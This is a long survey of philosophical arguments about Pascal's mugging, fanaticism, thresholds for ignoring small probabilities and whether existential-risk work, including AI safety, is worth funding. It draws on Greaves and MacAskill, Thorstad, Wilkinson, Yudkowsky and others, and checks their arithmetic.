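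Greaves and MacAskill ask what a sceptic would have to believe to reverse the result. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.001% chance that $1 billion prevents it, then $100 saves an expected 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bed nets. They think it would be unreasonable to hold all three estimates, though they admit that others disagree.

Even Thorstad, a persistent critic, accepts that the multiplication may succeed in some cases. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021) considers the Space Guard Survey, which spent $70 million tracking about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Thorstad assumes that one of these asteroids strikes the Earth every 6,000 centuries, that an undetected strike has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and that the future holds 10¹³ lives, and he arrives at about $7 per expected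 life saved.

His inputs give a much higher price than $7 per life. The survey protects 10¹³ × (1 ÷ 6,000) × 10⁻⁶, or about 1,700 expected lives, at roughly $42,000 each. The $7 figure leaves out the 1 in 6,000. Bostrom's conclusion would hold even if he were wrong by a factor of ten billion, but here a factor of 6,000 determines whether the survey or the nets are more cost-effective. If the future held 10¹⁵ lives, the price would fall to about $420 and the survey would again be more cost-effective.

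Thorstad thinks cases like the asteroid survey are special. Huge possible benefits add little to an action's expected value if their probability shrinks faster than their size grows. In his example, an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance that it saves more than fifty lives is under one in a million, and the chance that it saves a quadrillion is so small that it adds practically nothing to the expected value. He adds that even dramatic events often have little lasting effect, as when Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

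### Fanaticism

The main objection to the approach is that it is fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁸ = 1 million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this objection as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

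One reply to the charge of fanaticism is that the probabilities aren't small enough for it to apply. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million risk of death, and people aren't considered fanatical for wearing helmets and seat belts to guard against it. A one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe is ten times larger than that risk.

They concede that the reply works better for a society than for one donor. At their price, a $10,000 gift gives a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing catastrophe. (The paper gives this figure for a cost of $10 billion, but that cost would make the chance 1 in 100 billion.) Their nearest everyday comparison is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which might cut the risk of death by one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear seat belts on short trips for that reason.

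So a government could fund AI safety without being fanatical, while a donor who gave to the same programme might be fanatical. It would be odd if spending a dollar on the programme were foolish just because the dollar came from a smaller budget. Greaves and MacAskill prefer to trust the judgement about society over the one about the donor, because psychologists have found that people handle very small probabilities badly.

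Their other reply is that rejecting fanaticism also has serious drawbacks. They draw on *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020), which begins with God giving a dying person a ticket for more life.

To illustrate the paradox, suppose the dying person's ticket gives one more year of happy life for certain. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade, since it raises the expected number of years almost tenfold. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, with each swap multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 20,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has only about a 1 in 490 million chance of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

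Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory approves of every swap, and so of giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something enormous.
- A timid theory approves of stopping somewhere. At that point the holder must refuse to lower the probability by a thousandth of itself, no matter how much longer the new ticket would let them live.
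- A non-transitive theory approves of each swap but denies that the last ticket is better than the original. Someone who follows it might pay a little for each of the 20,000 swaps, then pay again to get the first ticket back.

Expected value theory is reckless if value has no upper limit. Anyone who rejects recklessness has to accept timidity or give up transitivity, the rule that a chain of improvements always ends somewhere better than it began. Greaves and MacAskill report that timidity also leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases and makes the value of an option depend on things the option cannot affect.

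Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher who worked with them at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, developed that last point in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Suppose someone avoids fanaticism by capping value, so that each additional good life counts for less as the total rises. The value of a thousand more good lives then depends on how many there have already been. To choose between the safe option and the gamble, this person may have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism will sometimes refuse a gamble even though they know they would accept it whatever they later learned. He concludes that fanaticism, though strange, is easier to accept than its denial.

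The ceiling has some intuitive appeal. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world of a hundred billion happy people who live freely and at peace on an unspoiled planet. It says that no future seems so much better that it would be worth trading this world for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If this world is near the ceiling, most futures without a catastrophe may be near it too. A ceiling would therefore help maxipok by making futures either good or nearly worthless, but it would also remove the astronomical numbers that Bostrom used to support the rule.

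### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Supporters of this idea have chosen very different thresholds. According to Thorstad, the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet recommended discounting probabilities around 10⁻⁵, Émile Borel chose 10⁻⁶, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently proposed 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, have a high probability of ending up needlessly "poor and on death's door". He wants them to round very small probabilities down to zero, however much is at stake. Thorstad describes the paper as a defence of fanaticism, but Monton is arguing against fanaticism.

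The choice of threshold makes a great difference to existential risk work. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion programme is right at Condorcet's threshold and exceeds Borel's by a factor of ten. Bostrom's one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk and the $10,000 gift both fall below these two thresholds but are well above Monton's. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻²⁰ falls below all three. Borel's threshold is two billion times Monton's, and nobody has given a convincing reason to choose one of the three over the others.

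Any threshold is also timid. Under Borel's, a 1.01 in a million chance of saving humanity counts in full and a 0.99 in a million chance counts for nothing, so no prize could justify accepting the slightly lower probability. The result also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If a poisoner is certain to kill one random resident of a city of ten million, each resident has a one in ten million chance of dying, and a rule that ignores each of these chances ignores a certain murder.

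The obvious fix is to add the chances together before applying the threshold, but someone then has to decide which possibilities to group, and with enough grouping almost any risk can exceed the threshold. *Against the de minimis principle* argues that the rule either ignores risks that matter, such as a person's certain death, or requires more information and mental capacity than ordinary people have. ("De minimis" is the legal term for something too trivial to consider.)

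Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to defend the idea by changing what makes a risk small. He replaces probability with "normic risk", which depends on how abnormal an event would be. Winning a lottery is extremely improbable but wouldn't be abnormal, since some ticket has to win. It would be abnormal for a fair wheel to stop obeying the laws of physics. This might explain why people dismiss a mugger's claim to magic powers more readily than an equally improbable lottery win. Normic risk would be much harder to apply to the first superintelligent machine, because nobody knows what would be normal for one.

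### A mugger who has read the literature

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* argues that magic does not reliably separate absurd cases from serious ones. In it, a mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub, hands him a pile of papers that includes Bostrom's, and asks for a pint of beer. The mugger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. He adds that the brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines, and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish one in time.

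Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance. If the plague is real, he gives the story about the brewery a one in a million chance. He has already agreed that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, so the pint saves:

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to go extinct early anyway, which would make the pint worth a tenth of a life. The mugger replies that a life is about 20,000 days, so the pint is still worth 200 days, and Pascal buys the drink. The mugger's figure should be 2,000 days, a tenth of 20,000.

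A probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is twice Monton's threshold, so even someone who followed Monton would have to pay the mugger. Someone who followed Borel's rule could refuse to pay, but the rule would also forbid the $10,000 gift to AI safety.

Pascal can answer the mugger without appealing to a threshold. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, £2 spent on AI safety would cut existential risk by more than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, at least twenty times the reduction he thinks the pint would bring. A careful maximiser should therefore donate the £2 to AI safety instead of spending it on the pint. People who fall for this kind of mugging have usually calculated the expected value of one option without comparing it with the alternatives.

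The mugger's parting threat is more troubling. He says that every action has some tiny chance of causing or preventing extinction, so these chances will decide everything Pascal does. If Pascal drives to one shop, he will pass an embassy, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to secure peace. Pascal replies that the same shop has calming blue packaging, which might keep some future leader from a rash decision, and suggests treating all these chances as equal. The mugger points out that they would have to be *exactly* equal, and that Pascal has no reason to think they are.

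Nobody could live like this, and expected value theory doesn't require it. Pascal has no idea which shop is safer, and he could do more for humanity than spend his life trying to find out. But he is then relying on judgement to decide which tiny chances are worth calculating.

### Expected values that do not exist

Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined, even if every possible outcome has a finite value.

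He illustrates the trouble with the Pasadena game. Imagine a player who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes one toss she gains 2 units of value, if it takes two she loses 2, if three she gains 8/3, if four she loses 4, and so on. Multiply each payoff by its probability and the expected value is:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum approaches 0.69. If she takes two gains for every loss (1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …), the sum of the same terms approaches 1.04. She can reach any total by changing the order. The outcomes are possibilities with no correct order, so the game has no expected value.

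A smooth probability curve can behave in the same way. In what Wilkinson calls the Agnesi game, the probability density of a value v is 1/(π(1 + v²)). Values between 1,000 and 10,000 add about 0.73 to the expected value, as does each tenfold range after that, so the positive values add up to infinity. Negative values subtract just as much, so the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

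Wilkinson offers two reasons to think that the future is like this. The first is that somebody might someday play a Pasadena game, and any probability of that above zero leaves the whole future without an expected value. He gives this reason little weight, since a person may reasonably claim to *know* that nobody ever will. The second, which he relies on more, is a model of the very distant future. Beyond some date, perhaps a thousand years away and perhaps a billion, we have no evidence about particular events. Wilkinson models value after that date as the sum of the value in separate clusters of civilisation that can spread and found new ones. He argues that the resulting probabilities are at least as badly behaved as those in the two games.

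If he is right, and total value is what matters, then expected value theory cannot rank any option above any other, not even preventing extinction above doing nothing. The derivation of maxipok also fails, because there is no V to multiply by P.

Wilkinson doesn't accept this result. He proposes an extension of expected value theory that can compare such prospects, and uses it to recover an even stronger case for longtermism. As an alternative, he considers risk aversion, which might weaken that case. Bostrom's calculation, the boldest in this literature, avoids the problem only because it stops at 10⁵² lives and leaves out the small probabilities of anything larger.

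### Is a 1% credence enough?

In late 2025 two philosophers argued about how much credence a hypothesis needs before it dominates an expected value calculation. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) responded to Thorstad's claim that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Thorstad had argued that if the hypothesis is false, preventing a catastrophe today would be worth far less than people like Bostrom suppose.

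Chappell replies that "probably false" isn't enough. Suppose a person is 99% confident that averting a catastrophe would save ten billion lives, because another catastrophe would follow before long, and 1% confident that it would secure all 10¹⁶. The expected number is:

0.99 × 10¹⁰ + 0.01 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 10¹⁴

Nearly all the expected value comes from the model that this person thinks is almost certainly wrong. To show that the stakes are low, a critic has to show either that this model is vanishingly unlikely or that an equally credible model has equally large stakes in the opposite direction.

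Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to the 1%. He complains that when he asks for evidence for the time of perils, longtermists assign it a "nontrivial" probability and say that this is all they need. He compares this with Pascal's wager, where anyone can invent another god. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If he gave it a nontrivial probability, he would have to include an astronomical amount of misery in his expectations.

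Thorstad's more serious point is that most bold claims about the distant future *must* have low probabilities, because they contradict one another and at most a hundred incompatible claims can each have a probability of 1%. The version of the time of perils that produces huge values also combines several claims: that risk is now about 10–20% per century, that it will drop within a few centuries, that it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. The combination might be implausible even if each claim is fairly plausible.

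He also warns that nobody can make this move over and over. Each time someone settles for a 1% credence, the expected value falls by a factor of a hundred. If four independent doubts each leave a 1% chance, Bostrom's hundred million lives shrink to one:

10⁸ × (1/100)⁴ = 1

The argument withstands many more such discounts if it starts from 10⁵² lives, but Thorstad also doubts that figure. The discounts also shrink the chance of making a difference. Six of them would reduce Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 to 10⁻¹⁷, which is below even Monton's threshold.

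Chappell replied, in the comments on a forum copy of the post, that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was making a point of principle about how expected value works, and that the 1% was an illustration for people who already find the time of perils credible. He wasn't trying to persuade anyone who thinks its probability is negligible. He added that he had allowed for opposing scenarios, and that he considers the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils.

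Chappell is right about the principle, so showing only that the time of perils is unlikely does not refute the argument. But the principle gives no reason to choose a probability of 1% rather than a much smaller one, and Thorstad is right to ask for a reason. Another commenter suggested that this was the real disagreement, and was inclined to side with Chappell against anyone whose credence was below about 1 in 10,000.

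The exact credence matters less than its rough size. If the hypothesis is the only route to 10¹⁶ future lives, a credence of 1 in 10,000 still leaves a trillion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. A credence of 10⁻¹⁵ leaves only ten lives, and Thorstad mentions that figure as one that might still be too generous, though he doesn't commit to a number.

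## The view that the risks are large enough to need no such argument

Many people who work on existential risk think the probabilities are high enough to matter even without considering the distant future. In their view, a 10% chance that everyone now alive will die in the next few decades would be reason enough to try to prevent it, without estimating how many people might live over the next billion years.

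### Yudkowsky on tiny probabilities

Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, takes this view. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), he complained that people dismiss gambles with large payoffs as forms of Pascal's wager. One of his examples was cryonics, which means freezing people who have just died in the hope of eventually reviving them. People compare it to Pascal's wager when advocates mention the possibility of a thousand more years of life. Yudkowsky replied that Pascal's argument fails because its God is extremely improbable and because equally improbable gods would reward the opposite behaviour. A large payoff is not evidence that a gamble has either of these faults. He thought cryonics had a reasonable chance of working, given what neuroscientists believe about how the brain stores memories.

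The person who asks "isn't that Pascal's wager?" may still have a point. An advocate who promises a thousand years without mentioning a probability has given only half of an argument, and the question can be a way of asking for the probability.

In 2013 Yudkowsky rejected any argument about existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a large impact. One practical reason he gave was that anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. A reader joked in reply that such a person would fail 9,999 times out of 10,000. This is a good objection, because people who take long shots already know they will probably fail and think the prize is worth trying for anyway.

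His other reason is stronger. Several developments could decide humanity's fate, including AI, advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. If one of them has only a tiny chance of mattering, another should have a larger chance of an equally large effect, and people can work on that instead. Suppose one danger has a 1 in a billion chance of causing extinction, another has a 1 in 20 chance, and the same effort would remove the same fraction of either risk. Working on the second does 50 million times as much good, however much the future is worth. But if only very unlikely dangers were left, people would still have to decide whether those deserved any effort.

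Yudkowsky said that he was usually comfortable dropping a one-off probability of 0.1% from his calculations, but that 10% was much too high to drop. He applied this standard to whole projects rather than to individual contributions. When a reader asked whether it was Pascalian to give $100 to MIRI, Yudkowsky's AI research institute, he said it wasn't, because in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar has only a tiny chance of making the difference.

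Yudkowsky also warned that people who stop multiplying small probabilities by large stakes have to be careful about how they arrive at those probabilities. A sceptic can nearly always find a reason to lower a probability, such as that most big ideas fail, or that most people who think the fate of the world depends on them are cranks. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, but a sceptic lowers it to 1 in 10,000. If he multiplies, he still expects 800,000 deaths and takes the danger seriously. If he has learned to ignore small probabilities, he does nothing. His mistake of acting on small probabilities had partly offset his mistake of underestimating the risk, so correcting only the first leaves him worse off.

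### Szilard, Rabi and Fermi's "ten per cent"

Yudkowsky's main example comes from the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration* (1968), he spent years looking for an element that would sustain one. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent.

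A few weeks later Szilard learned that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium. He saw at once that the fragments would be too heavy for their electric charge, so they ought to emit neutrons. He expected a war and wanted physicists to keep the idea from Germany, so he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to speak to Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the same possibility and was already discussing it.

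Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" The two men went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium released neutrons when it split, and that a chain reaction might then follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

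Rabi didn't calculate an expected value, and he didn't need to, because the next step took little money or time. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and his colleague Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in an afternoon. A 10% chance of atomic bombs plainly justified spending an afternoon and $2,000 to check, and a 1% chance would have too.

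Yudkowsky thinks the real lesson is that Fermi's estimate of the probability of a chain reaction was too low. In his view, no physical argument made one improbable. Physicists should have expected it from what they already knew, and they would have learned a new fact about nature if it had turned out to be impossible. The lack of a demonstration was weak evidence against it, because nobody would have expected one at that stage even if a chain reaction was possible. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi made the figure up, and that he might have said "one per cent" or "one in ten thousand" to end the conversation if he had foreseen Rabi's reply.

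This judges Fermi too harshly. A chain reaction turned out to be possible, but that doesn't make a 10% estimate wrong, because one in ten claims correctly given a 10% chance turn out to be true. Physicists still had to measure whether uranium released neutrons, and whether it released enough. They also knew that uranium in the ground doesn't explode. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers that last point by saying that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't. That explains why a chain reaction remained possible, but it doesn't show that Fermi should have thought it likely.

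Yudkowsky also credits Rabi with a higher probability than Fermi's, but in Szilard's account Rabi disputes only the word "remote", not the 10% figure. Szilard thought it very likely that uranium released neutrons, yet he said he and Fermi disagreed about caution. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Nina Byers, in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard's recollection that the two rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about "principles of action". The story is therefore better evidence for Rabi's point than for Yudkowsky's. People who agree that the chance is 10% can still disagree about whether to act on it, and Rabi was right that they should act.

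The 2025 supplement accepts part of this. It says that a 10% chance isn't remote, and adds that a sufficiently remote possibility wouldn't be worth thinking about even if it could kill everyone.

### Would the rule doom a planet in danger?

Yudkowsky tests any rule about how to reason when the stakes are high by imagining a planet that really is in danger and asking whether the rule would stop its inhabitants from saving it. If it would, he discards the rule.

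Yudkowsky objects to the rule that anyone who believes they can affect the fate of the world should assume they are a crank. Following such a rule means assuming in advance what kind of world people live in, when the point of reasoning is to find out. The rule would save some people from wasting their lives if the planet were safe, but if it were in danger, Szilard and everyone else who had noticed the problem would have to give up, however good their evidence was.

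The test catches only underreaction, though, so a rule to drop everything for any danger that anyone mentions would pass it easily. Yudkowsky recognises that overreaction is also a mistake, because someone who panicked at every 0.01% chance of disaster would find dozens of them and have no time left for a likelier one.

His own habit of dropping probabilities of 0.1% doesn't clearly pass. Suppose a planet faces 1,000 independent dangers, each with a 0.1% chance of destroying it. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them will, yet people who considered the dangers one at a time would dismiss them all. For well-defined risks, Yudkowsky suggested grouping similar ones and working on them together. That would suit asteroids, but it is less clear who would do the grouping if the thousand dangers had little in common.

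### Doing without longtermism

In 2022 several writers argued that effective altruists should stop introducing existential risk through longtermism, the view that people should do much more to protect future generations. Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He concluded that misaligned AI might kill people now under about 50 and everyone they know. People can worry about that without caring about the distant future. The same goes for nuclear war and pandemics, since most projects that funders support are meant to prevent disasters within 10 to 30 years.

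Alexander thinks that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the near future will rarely disagree about what to do, and he had to invent a case in which they would. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth, and suppose that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option is then worth 100 million lives. Someone who cares only about people now alive will be indifferent, while a longtermist will choose the chance of preventing the war. Alexander doubts that anyone will ever face such a choice, because nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty.

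In *Post 45* of his blog, Nanda (2022) reduces the case for existential risk work to two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda works on AI safety but is sceptical of total utilitarianism, cares more about people alive now than about distant generations, and doesn't really call himself a longtermist. He says these views make almost no difference to what he does.

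He supports the first figure by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence under severe constraints, so engineers can probably do better, and that specifying the right goal for a powerful system is notoriously hard. His own estimate for AI is 10–20%, and he uses 1% as a figure that more people might accept. For biology, he asks the reader to imagine COVID with the 30% death rate of smallpox, or a virus designed to be worse than anything in nature.

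Nanda admits that he relies on a principle related to maximising expected value, but he considers his version much weaker. Even people who reject the formal theory want bridges and planes to fail far less often than once in a thousand times. This is a good reason to take a 0.1% chance of extinction seriously. It doesn't explain why the threshold should be 0.1%, since people want planes to be much safer than that.

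*What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, an article in the newsletter Slow Boring, also holds that trying to curb existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". Karnofsky writes in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* that he is convinced about risks such as advanced AI mostly because they are very big and very neglected. He thinks they would deserve attention even on much lower estimates of how many people they might affect, but he is less sure that people should work on them if the risks were very small. His position can therefore change with the evidence much more easily than Bostrom's can. If Karnofsky came to believe that AI had a one in a million chance of causing extinction, he might well turn to something else.

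### Risks that people already guard against

The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that these probabilities are ordinary. About 1% of people have red hair. If a library gives away free ice cream one day a week and you can't remember which day, nobody would call it Pascalian reasoning to walk over and check on a one-in-seven chance.

People also guard against much smaller risks, as Lewis showed with airline pilots. In "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian", he extends the point to buildings, of which perhaps one in a million or fewer collapse each year. A careless inspection will almost never cause a collapse, but people still want inspectors to be careful and don't think that careful inspectors have fallen for Pascal's mugging.

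Dividing a risk into small parts can make it look negligible. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road without looking both ways carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who did this once a day for fifty years would have about a 14% chance of being badly hurt. He therefore proposes that a risk should count as non-negligible if it exceeds one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it, not every one.

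A single voter also has little chance of affecting the outcome of an election. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Wiblin (2012) estimates that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result. People argue about whether the candidates differ enough to make volunteering worthwhile, but Wiblin has never heard anyone dismiss it merely because it combines a small probability with a large payoff.

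Wiblin guesses that a talented person who devoted their life to preventing a global catastrophe would have a chance of success ten or a hundred times lower than the volunteer's, which puts it between one in a million and one in a billion. The payoff would be many orders of magnitude larger, and he sees no point between the two cases at which people should stop trusting expected value. A cut-off would also produce strange advice. With a threshold of one in a million, a person with a 1 in 10 million chance of success should refuse a project, but a group of 100 such people, with a combined chance of about 1 in 100,000, should go ahead.

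Lewis calculates the value of a single vote. On some early estimates, the chance of casting the deciding vote among n voters is between 1/n and 10/n, which is at best 1 in 10 million in an electorate of 100 million. Suppose the better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million residents. The expected value of the vote is then a thousandth of a cent to the voter and $3,000 to the country. Someone who refuses on principle to consider such small chances can't give this reason for voting.

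The comparison shows that a small probability of success doesn't make an activity foolish, but not that existential risk work has a probability of the same size. Analysts can estimate the chance of a deciding vote from how often elections are close, whereas Wiblin's figure for preventing a catastrophe is a guess. He later supposed that humanity had a 10% chance of building superintelligent AI within a century, and that five people could, over their careers, raise the chance of making it safe by 0.3 percentage points. Together they would have a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or about 1 in 17,000 each, which is 60 to 60,000 times his 2012 estimate. The later estimate assumed that five people would increase the field's effort by a fifth, and the field has grown enormously since.

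Wiblin and Lewis also keep the expected value calculations that Yudkowsky wants to avoid. Lewis says that if airlines or asteroid hunters are spending too much on safety, it is because the costs outweigh the expected benefits. These comparisons answer the charge of fanaticism, but they don't show that the calculations are unnecessary.

### Whether anyone can make a difference

These points do not answer Thornley's objection, raised in April 2026, that a high baseline risk does not show what a person can do about it. In Thornley's example of God's coin, if the victim puts the chance that the stranger can fix the toss at one in a trillion, handing over the wallet cuts the chance of hell from 50% to 49.99999999995%.

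Szilard's campaign for secrecy is a real example of the difference, because a large chance that the bomb was possible didn't give him a large chance of keeping the research secret. He was right about the danger, and in February 1939 he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot to ask that nobody publish. Joliot's group published anyway, and the head of physics at Columbia then decided that Szilard and Fermi should do the same. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* says that Fermi wanted to publish and lost the argument, but by Szilard's account of the neutron results, Fermi won it.

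Thornley defends AI safety by arguing that the situation is still open and that everyone is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is encouraging, but it is a weak argument. Suppose a person has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading each of four people in turn, and the last one's decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The chance of making a difference by this route is 1 in 10 million. If the chance of persuading each person is 1 in 100, it falls to 1 in 100 billion. A person may have many such routes, but someone still has to estimate how many there are and how likely each is to work.

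One reply is that the argument is often about what a society, rather than an individual, should do. If a critic calls it Pascalian for the US government to spend heavily on AI safety, someone who answers that the risk is 10% is assuming that a government could greatly reduce a risk of that size if it tried. In the discussion after Thornley's post, both sides accepted this assumption as reasonable but agreed that the corresponding assumption about one individual is much too doubtful to leave unstated.

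Another reply is that small contributions add up, as in Kosonen's example of many people who could each launch a defence against an asteroid. Suppose that 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. With eight billion people alive, they save 80 million lives in expectation. On average, each person accounts for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk and 8,000 of the lives saved, or 200 per year of a forty-year career.

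This answers Thornley's objection only when the contributions add up. If a million people hand their wallets to the same stranger, the chance that he controls the coin is still one in a trillion, because all their contributions depend on one improbable claim. AI safety work could have the same problem if every project relied on the same mistaken idea about how advanced systems will behave. This is less likely if some people study how models work, others negotiate treaties and others secure laboratories, because one group can fail while the others succeed.

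The contributions also have to reduce the risk on balance. Thornley agrees that people should subtract the chance that their work causes a catastrophe from the chance that it prevents one. If a researcher has a 3 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2 in a million chance of causing one, the net chance is 1 in a million. Campaign volunteers could also end up helping the opposing candidate, but they usually have a fairly good idea of which candidate they are helping.

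### Attention and priority

Even if all these replies succeed, they show only that existential risk deserves serious effort, as do most causes people care about. Nanda concedes that someone could accept his argument and still reasonably consider climate change, global poverty or factory farming an even bigger problem, though he would disagree.

Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested the claim that longtermism makes no difference by counting only people now alive, using rough figures from other researchers. If $3 billion would cut a 10% risk from AI to 9.9%, it would save eight million lives in expectation, at $375 each. GiveWell's charities save a life for about $4,500. But Lifland estimates that animal welfare work achieves an equivalent benefit for about $450, and he considers all these estimates uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred.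 He concludes that people who care only about the present generation have no clear reason to put existential risk first.

A commenter added that the first billion dollars probably does far more good than later billions, and guessed that returns are now 10 to 100 times lower. On Lifland's figures, a twelvefold fall would make AI safety no better than GiveWell's charities. Another commenter pointed out that much of the risk is decades away, when many of the people Lifland counts will have died of something else.

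Preventing catastrophes short of extinction is also a strong competitor to AI safety. Lifland assumes a 40% chance of nuclear war this century, and that such a war would kill five billion people, usually without causing an existential catastrophe. He puts the cost of prevention at $1,250 per life. He says he treats nuclear war as no harder to prevent than an engineered pandemic, but the cost he enters for it is about ten times higher. If he used the same cost for both, preventing nuclear war would cost about $120 per life and beat AI safety.

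The philosopher William MacAskill replied to Alexander that any agreement between longtermists and everyone else would be fragile. People who care only about themselves and their contemporaries might decide that AI could bring them enormous benefits, perhaps even digital immortality, and that these were worth a small risk of extinction. They would then want to build it faster.

Alexander replied to Lifland that ordinary people don't choose causes by estimating lives saved per dollar. He argued that they wouldn't consult such an estimate to choose between helping prevent the death of everyone they love and helping give chickens bigger cages. He may be right about how people choose, but his answer is less convincing when the alternative is preventing malaria or nuclear war, which also threaten people's loved ones. He added that his own view rests on the thought that human extinction would be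 "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

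## The view that rough calculations should carry little weight

Karnofsky thinks that risks such as advanced AI deserve attention, but he distrusts a common way of arguing for work on them, which is to multiply a string of guesses and treat the enormous expected value that results as decisive. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post on GiveWell's blog, he argued that this is a mistake even when the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

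Karnofsky imagines a person who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and who guesses wildly that the same $1,000 would save two lives if given to medical research. Anyone who compares only the two estimates will let the child drown. He also worries about how charities would behave if donors chose this way. A charity could announce that its programme had the highest estimated value and then publish nothing about its results, since bad results could only lower the estimate.

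### Combining an estimate with a prior

Karnofsky's remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, which is what a person believed before seeing the estimate. Suppose one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, because three reviews are very weak evidence.

The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate had the same problem. Its solution was to treat every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. Applied to the two restaurants, this gives:

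- Three reviews: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97
- 200 reviews: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70

The ten extra reviews are the prior, and BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing ten rather than one or 100. Karnofsky believes the site once used a larger number, and that little-known beers overtook the popular ones when the site lowered it.

For charities, it isn't even clear what the average is. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with all health charities or with everything people do to help others. The spread of cost-effectiveness among charities matters too. David Barry, a commenter on the post, considered a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for about $100, and assumed that only the best 5% of charities achieve this. A typical charity then needs about $4,500 to save a life if 95% of charities fall within a 10,000-fold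 range, but about $260 if they fall within a tenfold range.

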